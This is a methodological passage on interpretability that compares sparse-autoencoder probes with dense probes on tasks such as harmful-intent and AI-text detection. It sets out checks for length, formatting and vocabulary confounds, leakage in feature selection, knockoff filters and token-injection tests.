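One argument for SAE probes was that they would be less prone to shortcuts. A dense probe can combine thousands of activation components, so it can pick up many faint correlations. A sparse SAE probe uses only a few features, and if those match the relevant concepts, it should work better *out of distribution*, meaning on data that differ systematically from the training data.

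In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They used harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text intended to get round a model's safeguards) to some harmful prompts and turned some harmful-looking text into innocuous requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocuous requests that the probes had not seen.

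The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 out of distribution. Probes with a single SAE feature did not fit even the training data well. SAE probes with about 20 features did well on the training data and on validation data from the same sources, but they were distinctly worse out of distribution. The researchers had expected the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

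They distinguish noise, which helps only on the training examples, from spurious correlations, which also help on new examples from the same source. More data stops a probe from learning noise but not spurious correlations. The SAE probes did well on the validation data, so noise was not their main problem. The probes had either relied on cues that stopped working or failed to capture enough of the concept.

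A further experiment supports the second possibility. The researchers trained one dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and another on the original activations. The table shows how much worse the probe trained on the reconstruction performed.

| SAE | Training | Test, same sources | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
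| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the performance loss was negligible on familiar data but more than 20 times larger out of distribution. A limit on the number of features cannot explain the loss, because the probe could use all of the reconstruction's dimensions. The SAE had discarded information that mattered little for the training data but helped on the new prompts.

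The study did find one good use for SAEs, which was exposing flaws in the datasets. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two datasets appeared to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions. The datasets also differed in other formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. The researchers normalised the formatting before running the main experiments, and doubted that they would have noticed the problem with dense probes alone unless they had read the data. They also pointed out that the SAE can come from a different model than the one the classifier will monitor, because the fault is in the dataset.

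This cleaning benefited the dense probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts. But because of it, the experiment did not test how sparse probes behave when an obvious shortcut is present. The earlier cases, in which the SAE probes used the shortcut, are better evidence on that question. DeepMind's result shows that a sparse probe can still generalise worse after researchers have removed the shortcuts they could find.

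### Sam Marks's objection

The DeepMind team cited these results, along with other negative findings, as a reason to give SAE research a lower priority. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the probing experiments did not really test SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a sparse probe on its features might not generalise much better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

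Marks is right that sparsity alone does not favour the intended concept. If an SAE has one perfect feature for burglary and another for question marks, and the training set phrases every innocent request, but no burglary request, as a question, then either feature separates the classes perfectly. Neither contrastive selection nor an L1 penalty depends on what the features mean. A better SAE might make both features cleaner without changing which one the probe uses. Smith and colleagues had listed this among the possible explanations for their result.

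The reconstruction experiment is harder to dismiss in this way, because there the SAE had lost relevant information. Marks accepted that poor reconstruction is a limitation of SAEs specifically. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, answered that he had changed his view because of several failed applications, not only this one, and that if dense probes work on a task people care about and SAE probes do not, that still counts against SAEs. He saw the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because they were poor SAEs or because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model. The DeepMind study is therefore good evidence against using these SAEs as a drop-in replacement for dense probes on this task, but weaker evidence about what a person could do by choosing among the features.

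Marks thought that second use was a fairer test. Someone would read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use, as he and his colleagues had done to remove gender from a classifier of professions. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar with a language model as the judge. They began with eight datasets, each with an out-of-distribution version made by translating the text, altering names, replacing historical figures with cartoon characters or using harder examples. Dense probes generally did better than SAE probes on these versions.

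For three tasks on which the SAE probe did badly, the researchers took its top eight features, generated descriptions of them, and asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank them by relevance. They also told o1 how the test data would differ, so it could rank lower any features likely to mislead. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the out-of-distribution AUC by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, identifying politicians, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight.

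These gains were much smaller than the drop from familiar to altered data, so spurious features were not the main reason for the failures. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best feature was described as "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC was 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase. Removing distractors would not help, since the feature tracked the right concept but only in English. Anyone whose classifier fails on new data should therefore check for missing coverage as well as shortcuts.

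Later work has narrowed the gap between SAE probes and dense probes, though dense probes remain ahead. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced a random 30% of tokens with an ellipsis while training SAEs, to break up words that often occur together. On the same eight out-of-distribution datasets, this improved the average result of SAE probes by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B. The improvement from a change in training suggests that some of the weakness lies in current SAEs, which supports Nanda's side of the argument.

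Dense probes also have limits. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests new combinations of familiar concepts with a toy example whose training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. SAEs fail to reconstruct the missing combination even with full supervision, and linear probes can also fail when there are more concepts than dimensions. *Sparse coding* recovers all three concepts. It searches for the best small set of features for each input instead of computing it in a single pass through an encoder. This suggests that the SAEs' failure may come from the encoder rather than from the idea of describing activations with a few concepts, though a toy example cannot settle what happens in a language model.

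Results from image models are more favourable. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), classifiers on SAE features generalise better out of distribution than classifiers on the original embeddings. The researchers speculate that training the SAEs on ImageNet, a large image collection, made the classifiers easier to fit. The DeepMind result may therefore not extend to every kind of model, although the evidence for text still favours dense probes.

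### AI-written text with the length held fixed

Few studies of SAE probes control for length, but an informal experiment by Scher (2024), *Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text*, does. The texts came from CHEAT, a dataset of scientific abstracts written by people or generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo from a paper's title and keywords. Scher cut every text to 49 tokens, roughly the length of the shortest, and averaged each feature's activation over those tokens. The SAE was for GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, and had 24,576 features. The table gives results on 2,000 held-out texts.

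| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 94.4% | 0.985 |
| GPT-2 activations | 92.4% | 0.978 |
| Counts of words and phrases | 90.9% | 0.973 |
| 12 linguistic measures, such as readability | 65.4% | 0.709 |

Truncating the texts kept Scher's probe from using document length as a shortcut. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, an audit of datasets for AI-text detection, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found that length alone separates the two classes in CHEAT with an AUC of 0.669. With every text cut to about 49 tokens, no feature had more chances to activate in one class than in the other. The probe's high accuracy therefore shows that SAE features can detect these AI abstracts without information about their original length.

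Sentence length can change a feature's mean even when all texts have the same number of tokens. The linguistic measures in the table included readability scores, which depend partly on sentence length, yet they did far worse than the SAE features. Sentence length may therefore have contributed to the result, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

Vocabulary is a more plausible explanation. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that a classifier based on word frequencies separates the full CHEAT texts almost perfectly, and that average word length differs between the classes. They regard this as a real difference in style, which no preprocessing can remove. Scher's best features also correlated more closely with particular words and phrases than the average feature did. One responded to the first noun after "this" or "the", as in "this paper", and its mean activation had a correlation of 0.66 with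 the count of "this". For many of the top 16 features, a classifier using eight correlated words or phrases matched the feature's performance. Whether these vocabulary cues are distractors depends on the classifier's purpose. They are legitimate evidence for recognising GPT-3.5-Turbo abstracts, but they may fail on another generator or a different prompt.

Scher's notes also show how easily the interpretation of a feature can change. One of the four best features seemed at first to concern attacks and security, but weeks later it looked more like a detector of grammatical mistakes, which were more common in the human abstracts.

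Later research used more varied data but no longer controlled for length. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAE features outperform raw activations on a large collection of human and machine text from a shared task at the COLING 2025 conference. But the researchers summed the SAE features over all tokens and averaged the raw activations, so the SAE classifier received much more direct information about length. Text length varied widely in the collection, and some older models wrote much shorter texts than the rest. Part of the reported advantage may therefore come from the pooling. Averaging both inputs, or summing both, would make the comparison fairer.

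The same paper comes closest to identifying a sentence-length distractor, but its evidence is inconsistent. The main text describes features 8689 and 14919 as very sensitive to sentence length. The appendix lists both under unusual punctuation and names two others, 1033 and 16028, as sensitive to length. The method behind that list compared long and short texts, not long and short sentences. Feature 8689 is among the best at detecting text from GPT-3.5 and later models, and elsewhere the paper interprets it as a sign of excessive synonym substitution. Anyone building a classifier would need new tests to find out whether 8689 tracks sentence length, unusual punctuation or synonym substitution.

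Punctuation alone would be a serious problem. Many human texts in the collection have spaces before commas or commas after line breaks, probably because of how they were processed. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found line breaks in 90.6% of the collection's human-written scientific abstracts and 26.3% of the machine-written ones. Four formatting measures alone separated the classes with an AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.613 for document length. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later SAE detector for the same collection, and features for code punctuation and other formatting are among its most predictive.

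## Checking a dataset and its selected features for a confound

Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best features seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to discover that only one of their datasets contained questions. Someone building a classifier can find many such problems earlier and with less work. The first two checks below need only the texts and their labels, so it makes sense to run them before training a probe.

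| Order | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train a classifier on length and formatting alone | It separates the classes |
| 2 | Train a classifier on word counts | It does about as well as the SAE probe |
| 3 | Compute the probe's AUC among texts of similar length | It is well below the overall AUC |
| 4 | Correlate each pooled feature with length within each class | Selected features correlate with length in both classes |
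| 5 | Predict length from all the selected features together | The prediction is accurate |
| 6 | Repeat the feature selection inside every cross-validation fold | The AUC drops |

### What length and formatting predict alone

The first check is a logistic regression on a small set of counts. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses 14, including text length, word length, sentence length and punctuation. The list in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also includes digits, capitalised words and whether a question ends in a question mark. Both papers probe a model's internal activations without an SAE, but the check is the same for SAE probes because it doesn't involve the language model. Sentence length needs its own column alongside text length. Ranking the texts by character count, as in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite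 Rotation* (2026), is another useful check and requires no training.

An AUC well above 0.5 means that the dataset offers a shortcut, whether or not the SAE probe uses it. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of false statements that AI models make about chest X-rays, a classifier that used only the length of a response predicted whether it contained a false statement with an AUC of 0.843. Adding three other variables, including the model's confidence, raised this only to 0.858. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated methods of detecting false answers. A probe that is supposed to recognise the errors themselves should do clearly better than length, even though length may be a sensible cue here because a longer response has more room for an error.

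Length can predict the label even when its AUC is near 0.5, because such an AUC means only that neither class tends to be longer. In *HalluCXR*, 59.1% of the shortest fifth of responses contained false statements. The rate fell to 34.6% in the next fifth and then rose to 97.3% in the longest. If the shortest and longest texts in a dataset were equally likely to be positive and those in between were mostly negative, length could predict the label well and still have an AUC of 0.5. The regression can pick up such a pattern if each length band has its own column.

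Results can also differ between parts of a dataset. Length had an AUC of 0.782 across all the chest X-ray responses but 0.449 on narrowly targeted questions, where the responses were all short. A builder who combines several sources should therefore run the check on each source as well as on the combined dataset.

### What the words predict

The second classifier knows which words a text contains but little or nothing about their order. Its inputs are usually TF-IDF values (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which give more weight to words that occur in few texts. In the simplest version, the value of word $w$ in text $d$ is

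$$n_{w,d}\cdot\log\frac{N}{N_w}$$

where $n_{w,d}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $N_w$ is the number of texts that contain the word. Many implementations then rescale each text's values to the same overall size. This removes much of the information about length, so a TF-IDF classifier cannot replace the first check.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms the best classifier that has no access to the activations. Some probes barely outperform such a classifier. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained dense probes to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On responses from Gemma-3-12B-IT, a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only the text, reached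 AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08.

Words are often legitimate evidence, so a small gap does not prove that a probe relies on distractors. Reading a classifier's largest weights helps to show what it has learned. If they are on "lock" and "crowbar", it has probably learned something about burglary, but if they are on "hi" and "regards", it is probably separating the chat service from the help desk. To find out whether a particular SAE feature responds to those words, the builder has to insert them into other texts, as in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*.

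A large gap can mislead too. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000, so a poor result may only mean that the classifier needs more data. For a fair comparison, the text classifier should also be given all the text that the model has processed. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that dense probes beat TF-IDF modestly before a model reasoned about a decision and substantially afterwards, but the TF-IDF classifier had only the prompt, while the later activations could also reflect the words of the reasoning.

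A classifier based on word counts can do well on data like its training set and fail elsewhere, so it helps to test on data from a second source. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than a dense probe on the evaluation datasets. If an SAE probe still beats TF-IDF on new data, it is probably doing more than matching words.

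### A worked case: good and bad reasoning

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, ran both checks on an SAE they built to find features of good reasoning. They started with solutions language models had produced during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labelled a solution good if its reward was at least 2.0 and bad if it was at most 0.5, and excluded solutions that were very short or incoherent. Their main set had 1,000 good and 1,000 bad solutions. The good ones were much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453 for the bad ones.

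The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these solutions. The reward determined which texts the SAE trained on but did not enter its loss. To measure how well the features separated good solutions from bad ones, they used the *silhouette*, which compares distances within and between groups. For text $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other texts in its class and $b_i$ its average distance to the texts in the other class. Its silhouette is

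$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

and the overall silhouette is the average over all texts. A value near 1 means that each class forms a tight cluster far from the other. A value near 0 means that the classes overlap.

With all 16,384 features, the silhouette was 0.005. Nagilla and colleagues then kept only the features that individually separated the classes with a silhouette above 0.1. After they arranged the solutions on a map using UMAP, which places similar items close together, the silhouette was 0.79.

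The increase is weak evidence about the SAE as a whole, because the researchers chose features that separated these solutions and then measured the separation on the same solutions. The silhouette of 0.005, on the other hand, may understate how well the features distinguish the solutions. A few informative features hardly affect distances that depend on thousands of uninformative ones, so a classifier might do well even when the silhouette is close to zero. A fairer test would choose the features on one part of the data and compute the silhouette on another, ideally using solutions that the SAE had not trained on.

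Selection and mapping do not produce clusters with every SAE. Nagilla and colleagues repeated the procedure with a generic SAE for the same model, trained on ordinary text. Its silhouette was 0.012 with all features, and no single feature exceeded 0.059. A map of the 50 features that differed most between the classes reached 0.02. The researchers therefore attribute the 0.79 to fitting the SAE to the same 2,000 solutions. To test whether the reward mattered, they would need to train another SAE on similar solutions without filtering them by reward.

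The texts alone separated the classes fairly well, as the cross-validated AUCs show:

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases (TF-IDF) | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| The same without digits | 0.85 ± 0.02 |
| The same without answer-format cues | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| The same without either | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Length, closed reasoning block and boxed answer | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

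On held-out solutions, the full TF-IDF classifier reached 0.75. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the classes differ largely in completeness, meaning whether a solution reaches a well-formed answer. Completeness clearly plays a part, since a boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. This cue alone gives an AUC of 0.65.

It is less clear that completeness explains most of the difference. The range for the three structural cues is from chance to 0.90, and the text classifier was almost as accurate after the researchers removed the answer-format cues. Other vocabulary differences, perhaps due to the subject of the problems, may also matter. The study reports no AUC for a probe on the selected SAE features, and a silhouette of 0.79 is not comparable with an AUC of 0.84. All the results come from single runs on small evaluation sets.

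The AUC of 0.60 for length is surprisingly low, given that the median good solution is more than twice as long as the median bad one. This may be because the bad solutions included both short attempts and long ones that never finished (17% did not close their reasoning block). If so, length would be more informative than its AUC indicates, and a classifier with length bands would do better.

### Comparing texts of the same length

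The third check tests whether length raises the SAE probe's own AUC. The builder divides the texts into narrow length bands and computes the probe's AUC within each. In the earlier imaginary dataset, 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives have 60 tokens, and the rest have 20. A classifier that uses only length has an AUC of 0.80 on the whole dataset but 0.50 within each band. A probe that detects the concept should do well in both bands, although its AUC may be lower for short texts because they contain less evidence.

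*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) divides responses by length into five groups of roughly equal size, with both classes in every group, but cautions that length still varies within each group. This variation matters when interpreting the results of *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), whose detector had an AUC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every quarter of the data when grouped by length. The paper treats this as proof that length does not explain the detector's performance, but texts in the longest quarter ranged from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still have helped there. In the longest tenth, the AUC was 0.865 ± 0.080, but 31 texts are too few to tell whether the drop was real.

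If the length bands are narrow enough, a classifier that uses only length should have an AUC close to 0.5 within each band. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched correct and false answers by length across eight combinations of model and dataset, and length alone then had an AUC of 0.500 to 0.530. Matching is impossible if every positive is longer than every negative, because no band contains both classes. The builder then needs different data.

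Pairs of sentences with exactly the same length remove the remaining variation in length. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) used such pairs to study how many propositions, or separate units of meaning, human annotators found in Wikipedia sentences. The paper compared simple counts with linear regressions on sentence embeddings, which are dense vectors rather than SAE features. One of the counts came from CPIDR, an established method based on parts of speech.

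The raw correlation between a method's prediction $x$ and the human count $y$ may be due to the number of tokens $n$, so the researchers also computed a partial correlation. In terms of the three correlations between ranks, its standard formula is

$$r_{xy\cdot n}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xn}\,r_{yn}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xn}^2)(1-r_{yn}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that $x$ and $y$ would have if they were related only through length. Finally, the researchers formed 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different human counts, and checked how often each method gave the higher prediction to the sentence with the higher human count.

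| Method | Raw correlation | Partial correlation | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.810 | −0.042 | undefined |
| CPIDR | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Embedding, MiniLM | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Embedding, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Embedding, Qwen3 4B | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |

CPIDR did worse than chance when length could not help, even though its raw correlation of 0.659 looks reasonable. The embeddings still did better than chance, but two of the three had lower raw correlations than a simple token count. The evidence from the pairs is somewhat less precise than the published intervals suggest, because Li and colleagues resampled pairs as if they were independent, while each of the 539 test sentences appears in almost nine pairs on average.

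The same method works for an SAE probe. The builder pairs positives with negatives that have the same number of tokens and counts how often the positive gets the higher score. Pairing texts that also have a similar average number of tokens per sentence controls for sentence length.

### Finding the features that follow length

If the probe does worse on texts of similar length, the fourth check can help identify the features responsible. The builder correlates each pooled feature with length separately for positives and negatives, because a single correlation over the whole dataset would make good features look like length features. In the 80/20 dataset, a perfect concept feature that is active in every positive and no negative has a correlation of 0.6 with length, because positives tend to be long. Within each class, that feature has the same value for short and long texts.

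Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, makes this argument about a classifier's predictions and proposes a *partial confounder test*. The test checks whether the predictions are related to a nuisance property beyond what the label explains. With two classes, a simple version shuffles the lengths within the positives and within the negatives separately. This preserves the relation between length and label but breaks any other link between length and the predictions. The p-value is the share of many such shuffles in which length and the predictions are related at least as strongly as in the real data. Spisak warns that partial Spearman correlations can be unreliable when relationships are even slightly nonlinear. Exact-length pairs do not have this problem.

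A feature that correlates with length in both classes either tracks length itself or has a pooled value that grows with the number of tokens. If the correlation appears only among positives, longer positive texts may contain more of the concept. Features that each correlate weakly with length can still predict it when combined. For example, if we record only whether the earlier irrelevant feature, active on 1% of tokens, appears anywhere in a text, its correlation with length in the 80/20 dataset is about 0.22 among positives and 0.25 among negatives. Counting how many of 16 such independent features are active distinguishes a 60-token text from a 20-token one with an AUC of about 0.95.

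The fifth check therefore predicts length from all the selected features at once. A linear regression that predicts the logarithm of the token count is enough, as long as the builder evaluates it on held-out texts and within one class at a time. The builder can then repeat it for average sentence length. Accurate predictions mean that the features contain information about length, but the classifier's weights might still cancel it out, so it is useful to also run the partial confounder test on the classifier's output. It also helps to repeat the regression with randomly chosen features. If they predict length equally well, the cause is probably the pooling and not the selection.

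The comparison of long and short texts in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* can supply a list of individual features to inspect. Because it uses only human-written texts, the label cannot interfere. The steps are:

1. Choose the domains, such as news or reviews, that have more than 1,000 human texts.
2. In each domain, compute every feature's average value for the longest tenth of texts and for the shortest tenth.
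3. Keep the ten features with the largest differences.
4. Discard any feature that is not among the ten in every domain.

The last step reduces the influence of topic, because a feature for sport might correlate with length in news but is unlikely to do so everywhere. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the procedure found features 1033 and 16028 at layer 16, 7373 at layer 18, and 8684 at layer 20.

This list is probably far from complete. With sum pooling, the total for any feature that is active at a steady rate grows with text length, and comparing raw differences favours features with large activations. The listed features may also not be about length. Feature 16028 is among those most sensitive to commas after line breaks, and the researchers noticed through manual inspection that 1033 reacts to Markdown headings. Longer texts may contain more of these commas and headings. Dividing each difference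 by the feature's standard deviation and repeating the comparison with mean pooling would give a more useful list. To find features for sentence length, the builder should compare texts with long and short sentences but the same total number of tokens.

### Selecting features inside every fold

The sixth check is whether the labels of the test texts influenced which features the classifier uses. This happens if a builder picks the 16 best features using the whole dataset and then cross-validates only the logistic regression, and it makes the accuracy estimate too high. To avoid this, the builder has to select the features again in every fold, using only the training texts. The same applies to anything else the builder tunes using the labels, including the number of features, the pooling method and the layer.

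*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection* (Demircioğlu, 2021) compared the two procedures on ten medical-imaging datasets. Selecting features on all the data increased the best AUC on every dataset. The largest increase was 0.149, from 0.62 to 0.77, on a dataset with 183 patients and 1,004 features. The bias tended to be larger when there were fewer samples per feature, which suggests it could be large for SAE probes. A probe built from 2,000 texts and 16,384 features has about 0.12 texts per feature, compared with 0.18 patients per feature in that dataset.

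The error can produce an apparent effect where there is none. In *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, selecting features on all the data raised the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48. *Molecular signatures from omics data* points out that the same error can make a classifier appear perfect even when the labels are assigned at random. One can therefore test the whole pipeline by shuffling the labels and rerunning every step, including feature selection. The average AUC over several shuffles should be close to 0.5. *Represented but misread* includes such a test and also keeps all texts from one source group in the same fold, so that a classifier cannot benefit from training on texts closely related to a test text.

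It is safer to fit every step on the training texts only, including steps that use no labels. There are exceptions to the common rule of thumb, set out in *Structural neuroimaging as clinical predictor*, that a step causes leakage only if it uses the test labels. Under that rule, keeping the most variable features would be safe. In a pilot study that they later retracted, Li and colleagues rescaled the embeddings of 48 sentences using statistics from the evaluation sentences. This used no labels, but there were far more dimensions than sentences, so the regression could in effect memorise the answers. The pilot suggested that a modern embedding model was much better than one from 2021, with partial correlations of 0.58 and 0.14 respectively. With more data and a proper split, the older model did slightly better.

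Selecting features correctly does not remove a length confound, because every fold contains it.

### Knockoffs and false discoveries

A builder may also want to know how many features were selected by chance. If an SAE has 32,768 features, none related to the label, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about 1,600 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that imitate the correlations among the originals but are generated without using the labels. An irrelevant feature should therefore predict the label no better than its copy.

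The method fits an L1-regularised logistic regression to the originals and copies together. For each feature it compares the size of the two coefficients:

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If feature $j$ is irrelevant, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive values are due to chance. Let $n_+(t)$ be the number of features whose value is at least $t$, and $n_-(t)$ the number whose value is $-t$ or lower. The method uses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

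$$1+n_-(t)\;\le\; q\cdot n_+(t)$$

and keeps the features with $W_j \ge t$. Here $q$ is the target for the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of irrelevant features among those that the method keeps.

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M. The method needed more texts than features, so Enkhbayar considered only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With $q = 0.1$, the method kept 129 of them, at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a value of −0.158 or lower.

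The guarantee is only approximate here, because Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, while SAE features are mostly zero. Choosing features by average activation also favours dense features, which often track position. Seven of the ten top-ranked features were active on more than half of the inputs. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the training data, so it does not show how well the features would work on new reviews.

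The method does not support Enkhbayar's description of the 129 features as genuine, the others as noise or spurious correlations, and those with very negative values as misleading. Negative values are expected from irrelevant features, and a useful concept feature can fail if another feature carries the same information. A feature can also pass because of a spurious correlation, since the method only tests whether the feature is related to the label in the data. As *Rejoinder* (2019), a discussion of knockoffs in genetics, explains, the null hypothesis is that the label is independent of the feature given all the other features.

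In the burglary dataset, where harmful requests are short, a length feature helps predict the label and its knockoff does not. The length feature therefore passes for the same reason a burglary feature does, and collecting more data from the same sources will only make the result more certain. Adding token count as a column would test whether a feature predicts the label beyond length, but this works only for nuisance properties that the builder has thought to measure.

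*Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (Li, Sesia and colleagues, 2021) adapts the knockoff filter to find associations that hold across several environments, such as human populations with different ancestry. For an SAE probe, the environments could be datasets from different sources. The filter would then tend to reject a length feature if burglary requests were shorter in some datasets and longer in others, but it could still select the feature if they were shorter in all of them.

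## Testing whether a feature follows the concept or a cue

Dataset checks can show that a feature correlates with a nuisance property, but not whether the feature responds to the concept or to a cue that accompanies it. To find out, the builder has to edit the texts. The feature probably responds to the cue if it activates when the builder adds the cue to a text without the concept, or if it stops activating when the builder rewords a text to remove the cue but keep the concept.

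This test is needed even when a classifier's accuracy is high, as an experiment in image recognition shows. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained dense probes to detect 148 kinds of object in a vision model's activations. For each object, they then trained a second probe, using as positive examples only images that lacked the object but that the first probe had mistaken for it. Although trained without any images of the object, the second probes detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for guessing.

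### Token injection

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies such edits to SAE features that seem to track reasoning. The researchers took 1,000 texts containing worked reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, and cut them to at most 64 tokens. The reasoning texts came from either s1K, a set of hard mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, a set of questions on many subjects. For each feature, the researchers took the maximum activation in every text and computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of the typical spread within a group:

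$$d_i=\frac{\bar a_i^{R}-\bar a_i^{NR}}{s_{\mathrm{pooled}}}$$

$R$ stands for reasoning text and $NR$ for non-reasoning text. Dividing by the spread puts all features on a common scale. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates. In the main experiments their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text moderately to strongly.

The next step tests whether a few words are enough to activate each candidate:

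1. Rank the tokens in the reasoning texts by the feature's average activation on them. Do the same for sequences of two and three tokens.
2. Take 500 non-reasoning texts as a baseline.
3. Insert three of the top tokens, two of the top pairs or one of the top triples into non-reasoning texts. The study used eight variants, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or replacing random words with them.
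4. Compute Cohen's $d$ between the edited and the unedited texts for each variant.
5. Classify the feature by the largest of the eight effects.

The last column below converts each threshold to the chance that an edited text has a higher activation than an unedited one, assuming activations in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread.

| Class | Largest effect | Chance at the lower threshold |
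|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \ge 0.8$ | 71% |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$ | 64% |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$ | 56% |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$, or not statistically significant | – |

Taking the largest of eight effects slightly biases the test toward finding one. With 500 texts in each group, at least one of the eight would exceed 0.2 by chance for fewer than 1% of features.

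The study covers 22 configurations, meaning combinations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method:

| Configurations | Large effect | Any effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 main ones (Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama) | 23–66% | 45–90% |
| 2 with Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| 2 with Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| 2 with Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |
| 2 with Gemma 3 4B and other ranking methods | 59–65% | 95–96% |

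The paper's headline figure, that a few tokens activate 45–90% of the candidates, covers the 14 main configurations and counts small effects as well as large ones. In those configurations, an average of 44% of the candidates showed a large effect and 26% showed none. A few tokens can strongly activate many of the Gemma 3 candidates but hardly any of the Gemma 2 candidates.

Some of the effect may also have little to do with which tokens were inserted. The researchers compared edited texts with unedited ones and describe no control with random tokens. In the one configuration where they report results by variant, putting the tokens at the start had the largest effect for about 70% of features. Three unconnected words are an odd way to start any text, and activations near the start of an input are often unusual anyway. Inserting three random tokens in the same places would show how much of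 the change is due to the cue.

Injection also doesn't fully reproduce the effect of reasoning text. In the same configuration, it raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. But it raised the median only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 for real reasoning.

Comparing the top features from the two reasoning datasets is a simpler test, and it raises similar doubts about the candidates. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both datasets. A feature that tracked reasoning in general should rank high on both lists, but a feature for mathematical vocabulary or a particular style might rank high on only one. This test requires only a second dataset, so it is worth doing before any injection.

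### Counterexamples written by a language model

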